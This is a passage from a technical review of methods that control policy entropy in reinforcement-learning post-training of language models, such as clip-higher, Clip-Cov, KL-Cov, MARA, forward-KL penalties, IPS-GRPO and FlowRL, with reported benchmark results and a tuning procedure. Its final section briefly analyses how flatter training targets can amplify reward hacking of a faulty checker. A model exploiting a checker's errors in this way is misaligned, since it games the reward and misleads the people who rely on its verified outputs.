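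OPEFO added about two more points and kept entropy steady, but it is less clear that balancing caused the gain. The average $\lambda$ during training was 0.001, which changes an update by 0.1%. A run with $\lambda$ fixed at that value scored 49.8%, no better than one-update GRPO. The method also relies on Hao and colleagues' estimate of entropy change, which is approximate. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

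### How clip-higher fails

Clip-higher can leave entropy too low or too high. In the OPEFO comparison, it only partly prevented collapse, and entropy oscillated noticeably. Cui and colleagues also saw entropy become unstable while accuracy stopped improving. The entropy explosion in Qwen3-8B-Base described earlier happened with clip-higher enabled.

Clip-higher can also delay entropy collapse long enough that it seems to have prevented it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a small model trained to answer questions with a search tool. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps and learning stalled. The second and third used an entropy bonus, which was either too weak to prevent collapse or strong enough to make entropy explode. The fourth used clip-higher alone, and entropy looked stable for a good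 while before falling as it had in the first.

Verma concludes that clip-higher relaxes a limit on rare tokens but does not remove the pressure towards certainty. This matches Park and colleagues' formula, where removing clip-high eliminates one term but leaves the reward part. The fifth version kept the upper bound at 1.28 and added a limit on the tokens that seemed to drive entropy down. Its entropy fell slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats by step 750. This is one developer's experience with a single task, but it is a good reason not to judge clip-higher by a short test.

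### A procedure for moving the bounds

Changing one bound at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a change in entropy. The numbers come from the runs above and will need adjusting for other models.

1. *Check that clipping acts.* Log the clip-high and clip-low fractions separately, as shares of all response tokens. If both are zero because the program makes one update per batch, leave the bounds alone.
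2. *Record a baseline.* Train with bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 until entropy is clearly falling, and save a checkpoint from before most of the fall.
3. *Raise the upper bound.* From that checkpoint, train one branch at 1.24 and another at 1.28, with the lower bound still at 0.8. The clip-high fraction should drop and entropy should fall more slowly. If the fraction drops but entropy falls as fast as before, the reward part is dominant and a still higher bound is unlikely to help. If the fraction doesn't change, check that the program is using the new setting.
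4. *Try the lower bound separately.* Return the upper bound to 1.2 and raise the lower one to 0.83, then 0.85. The clip-low fraction should grow. Stop there, because entropy exploded at 0.9 in Park and colleagues' sweep.
5. *Combine the changes only if each helped but neither was enough.* Start the combined run with the smaller of the two steps on each side.
6. *Step back if entropy climbs.* If it rises past its starting value while accuracy stalls, return to the last good checkpoint and undo half of the most recent change.
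7. *Run the chosen setting for the full planned length.* Keep logging both fractions. A steady clip-high fraction with falling entropy means that something other than clipping is now driving the fall.

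## Limiting updates to the tokens that drive entropy

Changing the clipping range cannot stop a fall in entropy caused by the reward itself. Newer methods score each token by its likely effect on entropy, then cancel or weaken the updates for the tokens with the largest scores. Cui and colleagues proposed the first two of these methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Both methods use the same score. For token $i$ in a batch, with averages taken over all the batch's tokens,

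$$c_i = \big(\log\pi(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

The score is positive if a likely token has a high advantage or an unlikely token has a low one. In both cases the update tends to lower entropy.

Clip-Cov then does the following:

1. Find the tokens that score between 1 and 5.
2. Pick some of them at random, as many as 0.02% of the batch.
3. Cancel their gradients and train on the other tokens as usual.

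KL-Cov penalises the tokens with the highest scores for any move away from the policy that generated the batch, but keeps their gradients. It selects the top 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and uses a penalty coefficient of 1. In the published code, the penalty is the absolute change in the token's log-probability. If the probability of a token with an advantage of 1.73 has started to rise, the penalty cuts the weight of its update from about 1.73 to 0.73. If the advantage is 0.5, the penalty pushes the probability back down.

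At the first update on a batch, the policy has not yet changed, so KL-Cov has nothing to penalise. It therefore has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch, whereas Clip-Cov still works. Cui and colleagues made eight updates per batch.

### Why so few tokens are enough

In a batch of 2,048 responses with 1,000 tokens each, Clip-Cov cancels the gradients of about 400 of the roughly two million tokens. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

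The overall average is so small because large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The top 0.02% of tokens have an average score of 5.65, so they contribute 0.0002 × 5.65 = 0.0011, more than a third of the overall average. The top 0.2% have an average score of 3.11 and contribute 0.0062, twice the overall average, so removing them would make the average negative.

The first-order formula for entropy gives a similar result. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Rewarding the top token lowers entropy by 0.0027 nats per unit step, but penalising one of the rare tokens lowers it by 0.132, 49 times as much. At most positions in a response, one token is similarly near-certain, and the policy seldom samples a rare one.

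Cui and colleagues describe their target mainly as likely tokens with high advantages, but their settings must mostly select rare tokens in wrong responses. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a likely token's can be above the average by at most the policy entropy. With eight responses per prompt, the highest possible advantage is 2.65. If the average advantage is near zero, a rewarded likely token could score 5.65 only if policy entropy were above 2.1 nats. For comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 0.37. Once entropy is below about 0.38 nats, no rewarded likely token can reach Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1. In practice, both methods mainly limit how far training lowers the probability of unlikely tokens.

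### Results on Qwen2.5

Cui and colleagues trained two models on DAPO's mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. Scores are percentages. The last column is the plain mean of the seven published scores, which differs slightly from the published average.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Published average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
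| | Clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 79.2 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| | Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| | KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| 32B | GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| | Clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| | Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| | KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The gain over GRPO was about 2 points for the smaller model and 5 to 6 for the larger. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused potential from its earlier training. On AIME 2024, clip-higher alone gave the 32-billion-parameter model almost as large a gain as KL-Cov, but it lost 7 points on MATH-500.

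When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. Cancelling the updates from more tokens in Clip-Cov, or raising the penalty coefficient in KL-Cov, raised entropy further, and entropy was steadier with KL-Cov than with Clip-Cov. Both methods can control entropy, but Cui and colleagues found no relation between the level at which they held it and the model's accuracy, so their results don't show which level to choose.

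They also use the score to explain clip-higher. Raising the upper bound lets unlikely tokens into the update, and these have an average score of about −0.03. Clip-higher therefore adds low-score updates, while Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain high-score ones. Both approaches give low-score updates more relative weight, but clip-higher does so only indirectly because it selects tokens by their ratio.

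### Tests by other groups

Three other groups have used these methods as baselines. One of them (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*) compared KL-Cov with GRPO on two larger models. The table gives average percentage accuracy on each group's mathematics benchmarks.

| Group | Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
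|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | 41.2 | not tested |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.3 | not tested | 50.0 |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 51.1 | not tested | 57.3 |

The accuracy gains are small or absent on the 7-billion-parameter model and larger for KL-Cov on the two bigger models. But Huang, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with plain GRPO and one update per batch, so that each update used fresh responses. That model reached 57.4%, matching KL-Cov with eight updates per batch.

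Jin and colleagues found the benefit in pass@64, which rose from 71.3% with GRPO to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov. They also tried cancelling the gradients of a small set of positive-advantage tokens chosen at random instead of by covariance. This gave about the same accuracy as Clip-Cov (44.9% against 45.0%), but lower pass@64 (73.1% against 75.8%) and lower final entropy (0.06 nats against 0.21). The covariance score is therefore useful for choosing tokens, even though Hao and colleagues found that it barely correlates with the measured entropy change of individual tokens.

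### Later methods

Later methods replace the batch-wide covariance with other scores. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the table are average accuracy in per cent, first with GRPO and then with the new method.

| Method | What it scores | What it does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-discriminator clipping, Wang, Xie and colleagues | The discriminator $S$, relative to an average | Cancels the gradients of outliers, mainly in wrong responses | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024: 16.9 → 19.7, pass@32 50.0 → 56.7 |
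| STEER, Hao and colleagues | Size of the estimated entropy change | Multiplies the update by 0.7 to 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks: 44.2 → 48.6 |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, Jin and colleagues | Sign of the advantage | Multiplies positive-advantage updates by 0 to 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five benchmarks: 45.0 → 45.7, pass@64 71.3 → 73.2 |
| Lp-Reg, Huang, Xu and colleagues | Low probability in a wrong response | Adds a KL penalty against losing the token | Qwen3-14B-Base, five benchmarks: 57.4 → 60.2 |
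| Quantile baseline, Wu, Huang and colleagues | The response's reward against a quantile of its group | Gives about 80% of responses an advantage of zero | Higher pass@1 and similar pass@16 on AIME and AMC |
| SENT, Cao and colleagues | Token entropy, then covariance | Adds a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens | Ahead of other entropy methods at three model sizes |

**Entropy-discriminator clipping** cancels a token's gradient if its $S$ is too many standard deviations from an average. One version averages over the batch, and the other averages over the vocabulary at the token's position, as the exact formula requires. In wrong responses, the tokens far below the average are the rare ones for which a penalty would lower entropy. The method also works with one update per batch. The largest gain was on 500 held-out training problems, where Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 61.9%.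 On three other models, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points and sometimes fell.

**STEER** weakens updates that change entropy a lot in either direction, using the estimate $\Omega$ that Hao and colleagues derived. The weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-a\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right)$$

where the maximum is over the batch and $a$ is 0.357, which gives the most extreme token a weight of 0.7. A token with half the maximum change gets 0.84, and most tokens stay near 1. Because it treats rises and falls alike, STEER slows entropy down without choosing a direction. In runs with almost no ratio clipping, entropy fell at first and then held steady, and average accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO. It is surprising that such mild weights make so much difference, although averaging the main results over two runs gives them some support.

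**Positive-Advantage Reweighting** applies one weight to all positive-advantage tokens, so it doesn't need to score tokens individually. In the version that adjusts the weight according to entropy, the weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 at each step where entropy is at or above 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.05 at each step where entropy is below that target. Entropy stayed near the target. Two other versions raise the weight on a fixed schedule and gained less. The method did worse than GRPO outside mathematics, with 6.9% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 12.4% for GRPO. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov also scored below 8% there, so the lower accuracy seems to be linked to higher entropy.

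**Lp-Reg** tries to preserve words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can begin a new line of reasoning. Huang, Xu and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO gradually stop sampling these words at low probability. Lp-Reg makes a copy of the policy with the least likely tokens removed, and penalizes the KL divergence from that copy to the policy. The penalty applies to a token only if it is in a wrong response, its probability is among the lowest 0.5% or 1% in the batch, and that probability is above 2% of the top token's. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, a "wait" at 0.03 can qualify, but an out-of-place "cost" at 0.001 cannot.

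When Huang, Xu and colleagues removed the noise filter, entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed. The method also failed when they applied the penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead of those with the lowest probability. Lp-Reg kept a 32-billion-parameter model stable for about 3,000 steps, but with eight updates per batch on Qwen3-14B-Base it scored 57.1%, no better than KL-Cov at 57.3%.

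The penalty may not work by protecting individual tokens. With one update per batch and a filter that removes 1% of the probability, the published formula pushes up the logit of a "wait" token with probability 0.03 with a force of only 0.0003. An advantage of −0.58 pushes the same logit down with a force of 0.56. The gain may come more from the penalty's accumulated effect on the least likely tokens.

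**The quantile baseline** of Wu, Huang and colleagues changes the advantage itself by replacing the group's mean reward with its $K$-quantile. For a right-or-wrong reward and $K = 0.4$, the baseline is 0 if at most 60% of the responses are correct, and 1 otherwise. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 2.31 and the wrong ones have zero. If six are correct, the two wrong ones have an advantage of −2.31 each and the correct ones have zero. The model thus learns from rare successes on hard prompts and from remaining failures on easy ones.

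Wu, Huang and colleagues give a proof that this baseline limits both collapse and explosion, but the proof applies the covariance formula to advantages that do not average to zero, and the formula requires that they do. With fresh responses, a baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change the average gradient. The method may still stabilise entropy, because their runs reused each batch and clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. In the entropy explosion they studied on Qwen3-8B-Base, most of the growth came from responses with negative advantages, and on hard prompts this baseline leaves those responses out of the update.

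**SENT** trains on prompts in order of rising semantic entropy and adds a KL penalty on tokens whose entropy is below a threshold, with a stronger penalty on those that also have high covariance. Wang, Yu and colleagues left all of these low-entropy tokens out of training, which Cao and colleagues argue can make training unstable.

### Runs where entropy rises before reward collapses

All of these methods assume that the danger is usually low entropy, but in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, researchers at Layer 6 AI found that reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply in all four of their main settings. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics problems, and also trained Qwen3-4B on OTT-QA, a set of questions that the model answers by searching tables and text.

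They estimated each token's effect on entropy by taking the first-order formula of Wang, Xie and colleagues, dropping the learning rate and multiplying by the importance ratio.

The running total of these estimates followed measured entropy up to the collapse, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.95. The researchers then compared ordinary training with training under two filters. The first filter removed updates with an estimate above 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the setting, and the second also removed those below −0.1.

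| Training | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | Rose sharply | Collapsed |
| Without large entropy-raising updates | Stayed controlled | Stable to the end of the run |
| Also without large entropy-lowering updates | Rose earlier | Collapsed sooner |

The pattern was the same in all four settings. For Gemma3-4B trained on problems from MATH, ordinary training began to collapse at roughly 500 steps, and training with the two-sided filter at roughly 250. The two-sided filter removes more updates than the first filter, so the first cannot have worked merely by removing updates.

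On OTT-QA, raising the upper threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 let more entropy-raising updates through, and the run collapsed at about 700 steps. The effects went in the same direction across three random seeds. This is strong evidence that entropy-raising updates caused the instability in these runs, because the researchers changed only which updates counted.

The same estimate helps explain other methods. Training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy slowed the rise in entropy and prevented a complete reward collapse for Qwen3-4B. For Gemma3-4B, it only delayed the damage and reduced the running total less than it did for Qwen3-4B.

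### Choosing which updates to weaken

The two sets of findings are compatible, because one score identifies the updates that push entropy either way. Hao and colleagues sort tokens into four groups by probability and advantage. The correction depends on which failure is under way:

| Token | Effect of its update on entropy | If entropy is collapsing | If entropy is exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, in a right response | Lowers it | Weaken | Keep |
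| Unlikely, in a right response | Raises it | Keep | Weaken |
| Likely, in a wrong response | Raises it | Keep | Weaken |
| Unlikely, in a wrong response | Lowers it | Weaken | Keep |

Using the wrong method makes the problem worse. Clip-Cov would remove updates that were holding entropy down if it were used in one of Layer 6's runs, and Layer 6's filter would speed up entropy collapse in an ordinary Qwen2.5 run.

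Stale data may partly determine which failure occurs. Layer 6 made four updates per batch and deliberately chose clipping ranges that made collapse likely. The upper limit on the importance ratio was 10 instead of the usual 1.2. If an unlikely token in a correct response has become five times as probable since the policy generated it, its update, which ordinary clipping would have cancelled, counts five times as much and raises entropy.

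Staleness and loose clipping are not enough to prevent entropy collapse, though. Hao and colleagues let the importance ratio range from 0.01 to 6 when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and entropy still collapsed. Jin and colleagues found that extra updates on a batch speed up whatever change in entropy has already begun. The starting model and the task may therefore determine whether entropy rises or falls, while staleness may affect how quickly it does so.

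The model family also affects stability. Wang, Xie and colleagues could not keep InternLM3-8B from collapsing under plain GRPO, even with extra data filtering and tuning, but their clipping kept it stable. Their Qwen models did not have this problem. Family alone cannot explain whether entropy rises or falls, though, because it fell in their run with Qwen3-4B-Base and rose in Layer 6's runs with Qwen3-4B. Those runs differed in the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the clipping range and the number of updates per batch, and Layer 6 trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

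A developer can find out which column of the table applies by logging the sum of the positive estimates and the sum of the negative ones at every step. If the positive sum is larger and entropy is rising, running a short branch with one update per batch will show whether stale data is the cause. OPEFO, the balancing method for single-update training, makes the choice automatically because its $\lambda$ becomes negative when the increases outweigh the decreases, which weakens the updates that raise entropy.

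## Changing the reward or the divergence to make the target more diverse

Changing the clipping or filtering tokens affects the course of training but does not change the objective's optimum. If that optimum favours a few responses, slowing the fall in entropy only delays the loss of variety. Developers can instead change the reward or the divergence so that the optimum gives several good responses similar probabilities.

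### Why an exact optimum can be concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the target probabilities of two responses. The partition function cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the response with the higher reward is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely as the other under the target. When two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the target keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, as with A and B in the four-response example.

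GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself causes collapse, even when it is optimised perfectly. This is right for learned rewards when the regularisation coefficient is low, because these rewards rarely give two responses the same score. The conclusion is too strong for a right-or-wrong checker, because the target distribution keeps whatever variety the reference model's correct answers had.

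When the response with the lower reward is more likely under the reference model, the two responses are equally probable at one value of $\beta$, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. In a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, that value is 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. The preferred response switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$, as predicted.

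### Correcting the reward with MARA

One coefficient cannot balance every pair of responses, so GX-Chen and colleagues correct the rewards instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold above which a response counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor $z$. Setting the log-ratio between $z$ and another good response $y$ to zero and solving for the reward of $y$ gives

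$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log\pi_0(z) - \log\pi_0(y)\big)$$

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the four-response example, A is the anchor. At $\beta = 0.5$, B's reward becomes 1 + 0.5 log 3, or about 1.55, which gives B the same weight as A. The table compares the resulting target with three others, two of which are discussed below.

| Objective | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | A : B |
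|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 3 : 1 |
| Forward KL penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.490 | 0.163 | 0.217 | 0.130 | 3 : 1 |
| MARA, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.099 | 1 : 1 |
| Probability proportional to reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 : 1 |

Substituting the corrected reward into the penalised objective cancels $\pi_0(y)$ for good responses and leaves $-\beta\log\pi(y)$. MARA therefore works like an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ that applies only to good responses, with the usual KL penalty on the rest.

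The correction has to match the penalty, but GRPO divides the rewards, and not the penalty, by the standard deviation. With two correct responses out of eight and a small $\beta$, the target would make B about four times as likely as A. B's correction is also only 0.0011 at a coefficient of 0.001, so the noise from a handful of samples can easily hide it.

### Results with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. The experiment shows that the correction works, but it supports their diagnosis less strongly, because an exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Runs that settled on one answer, especially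 2, therefore lost variety during training.

For creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a reward model, and responses in an upper percentile of each batch counted as good. A different reward model scored the results at 1.28 for the ordinary method and 1.45 for MARA, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct ideas in ten responses rose from 3.88 with the ordinary method to 4.14 with MARA, which is within the noise. MARA with a forward KL penalty did better on both measures, with a score of 1.60 and 4.62 distinct ideas.

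In chemistry, MARA was applied to REINVENT, an established method for designing drug-like molecules. The table gives the number of different molecules above a reward threshold after 10,000 evaluations, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Threshold | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Amide reactions only | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
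| | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

MARA's gains are small and depend on tuning. When the researchers doubled REINVENT's weight on the reward, plain REINVENT found more molecules than MARA in three of the four comparisons. MARA also did not widen the range of molecular structures. In the first row, the number of structurally distinct clusters fell from 67 to 59.

### Forward KL as a penalty

The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is the reverse KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. Textbooks call fitting by reverse KL mode-seeking, because the fitted distribution may settle on one peak of the target. They call fitting by forward KL mass-covering, because the fitted distribution has to put some probability wherever the target does.

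GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition does not hold for penalties. A forward KL penalty leads to the same non-exponential target as GRPO's K3 penalty. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's ratio unchanged, so A stays three times as likely as B. When rewards differ, a forward penalty concentrates the target much less than a reverse penalty does, but the target is still concentrated. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9, a coefficient of 0.001 makes the better one about 200 times as likely, instead of $10^{43}$ times.

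They also prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not the same as fitting any fixed target by forward KL. Fitting a target by forward KL means imitating samples from it. Methods that sample many responses and train on the correct ones come close to this.

The textbook intuition holds when the policy cannot match its target exactly, but researchers disagree about whether it can. GX-Chen and colleagues treat a language model as flexible enough to match. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, regards an imperfect match as the normal case and argues that lowering $\beta$ then concentrates the policy on a few correct responses. He compares two imperfect policies, one that is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the reference model's mix of correct answers, and another that is right 98% of the time but gives one answer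 88% of the probability. The more concentrated policy scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Nobody has measured how closely a large model can match its target on long reasoning, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Dymetman instead uses forward KL to fit the policy to the reference model conditioned on the response being correct. Reverse KL cannot do this because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong response some probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates forward-KL fitting within each group of responses by adding a term that matches the policy's probabilities to those of a reward-based target.

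### Gains reported from other divergences

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, preserve pass@k. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the starting model and separate the prompts it nearly always solves from the rest. They train on the easy prompts with only the divergence, computed on stored correct responses from the starting model, and on the harder prompts with the ordinary reward and no divergence penalty.

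The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries from the Bird benchmark. Spider contains queries for other databases, and the mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks. Each cell in the middle columns gives accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token, followed by pass@16. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
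|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 / 67.7 | 73.0 / 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 / 71.8 | 71.0 / 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on easy prompts | 60.4 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS on easy prompts | 62.8 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL was no better than reverse KL on Bird itself, but it better preserved abilities that the training data did not exercise. Part of that advantage may come from splitting the prompts, which the reverse-KL run did not do. But the choice of divergence probably matters too, because when Li and colleagues tried intermediate divergences, pass@16 on Spider rose steadily from 80.1% to 83.6% as they moved towards forward KL.

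These results are consistent with the mathematics of GX-Chen and colleagues, who analyse a reward and a forward KL penalty acting on the same prompt. Li and colleagues give no reward on easy prompts, so there the policy is only trained to reproduce its old correct answers. The two groups do disagree about the explanation. Li and colleagues say that reverse KL forces the policy towards a single solution, but the exact optimum under reverse KL keeps A and B in a 3 to 1 ratio, as it does under forward KL.

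A difference in the training path could reconcile them. Suppose training has cut B's probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 and given nearly everything else to A. At a coefficient of 0.1, a forward penalty pushes B's logit up with a force of $\beta(\pi_0 - \pi)$, or 0.005. A reverse penalty pushes in proportion to B's current probability, with a force of only 0.00008. Forward KL is therefore about 60 times as strong at restoring a nearly lost answer, provided the program samples from the reference model. GRPO's K3 penalty has the same average gradient as forward KL but estimates it from the policy's own responses, and B would appear in only one of every 10,000 responses.

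Huang and colleagues change what the penalty covers, using a conditional KL penalty meant to preserve the mix of correct responses without holding back the shift from wrong responses to correct ones. At a coefficient of 1, it preserved that mix about as well as an ordinary KL penalty at 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

To stop likely answers from pulling ahead of equally good rare ones, Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward of each final outcome $o$ by the policy's current probability of reaching it:

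$$J_{\text{IPS}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\left[\frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\right]$$

The program treats the $p(o)$ in the denominator as a constant when it differentiates. With a separate logit for each outcome, the logits then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

and stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the four-response example, A's logit starts rising at a rate of 0.7 and B's at 0.9, so B catches up until both reach one half. The rate above is also the gradient for fitting the reward-proportional distribution by forward KL, so the method gets real mass-covering behaviour without sampling from the target.

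IPS-GRPO estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the group and divides the reward by that estimate. Suppose three of eight responses give the correct answer A, one gives another correct answer B, and four are wrong. Each A response then gets a reward of 8/3, and the B response gets 8. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are 0.26 for A and 2.32 for B, whereas ordinary GRPO would give both an advantage of 1.

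Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that each trained model found, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

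These are the largest gains in variety from any method of this kind. The chemistry results are less convincing because the REINVENT baseline looks weak. With any synthesis route allowed and a threshold of 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules and REINVENT found 418, but GX-Chen and colleagues found 1,614 with REINVENT using the same number of evaluations, though the set-ups may differ.

The method preserves variety only among the outcomes that the program counts. In a grid experiment, the policy kept visiting two equally rewarded destinations but still settled on a few routes to each. On a mathematics problem with one correct final answer, all correct responses share an outcome, so the scaling multiplies their rewards by the same number. GRPO's normalisation removes that factor, so the update is identical to ordinary GRPO. Encouraging several solution methods would require a program that can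 distinguish them.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, take their approach from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Instead of raising the average reward, they minimise a squared error:

$$\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - \lambda\,\hat r(y)\right)^2$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length, $\hat r$ is the reward normalised within its group, and $\lambda$ is 15. A small extra network learns $Z_\phi$, an estimate of the partition function. A clipped importance ratio weights the error when responses come from an older policy.

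The pressure towards collapse weakens because a response stops gaining probability once it reaches its target. In the four-response example, suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and each response is one token long. A correct response should then end up 3.24 times as likely as under the reference model. If A's probability has already risen fourfold, the loss pushes it back down while still pushing B's up.

Without the division by length, FlowRL's target is the usual exponential one with a temperature of 1/15. It is not proportional to reward, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as matching the full reward distribution. They prove that the average gradient matches that of the reverse KL to the target. Equally rewarded responses of the same length therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. Dividing by length also lowers the target's temperature, and for responses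 of 1,000 tokens it raises the reward's multiplier from 15 to 15,000. This fits the HypoSpace results, where FlowRL recovered about as few answers as GRPO.

FlowRL nevertheless achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, with 35.6% against 32.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.4% against 38.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions as nearly twice as diverse as those of the best baseline. The baselines again look weak, because FlowRL's 7B model scored 67.0% on MATH-500, while Cui and colleagues reached 78.8% by training a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on the same problems with plain GRPO.

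### What a flatter target costs

**Errors in the checker.** The reference model gives strange responses low probability, which protects against reward hacking, and a flatter target removes that protection. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. In the four-response example, the ordinary target would give this response about 0.0005% of the probability on accepted responses, while MARA would give it a third, the same as A and B. Training has to sample the response before this can happen, but after that both MARA and inverse probability scaling give it extra reward because it is rare.

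MARA treats all responses above its reward threshold as equally good, so a barely acceptable response gets the same target probability as the best one. A percentile threshold also labels part of every batch as good, even if the whole batch is poor. Targets proportional to reward need no threshold, but they change if a constant is added to every reward. If one outcome earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1, the mediocre outcomes together get 91% of the probability.

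MARA can reward unusual wording because it compares the probabilities of complete texts. Two correct solutions of 1,000 tokens can easily differ by 100 nats from phrasing alone. At a coefficient of 0.01, the less likely one would earn an extra reward of 1, the same as the reward for being correct. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test MARA on long mathematical reasoning, where this effect would be strongest.

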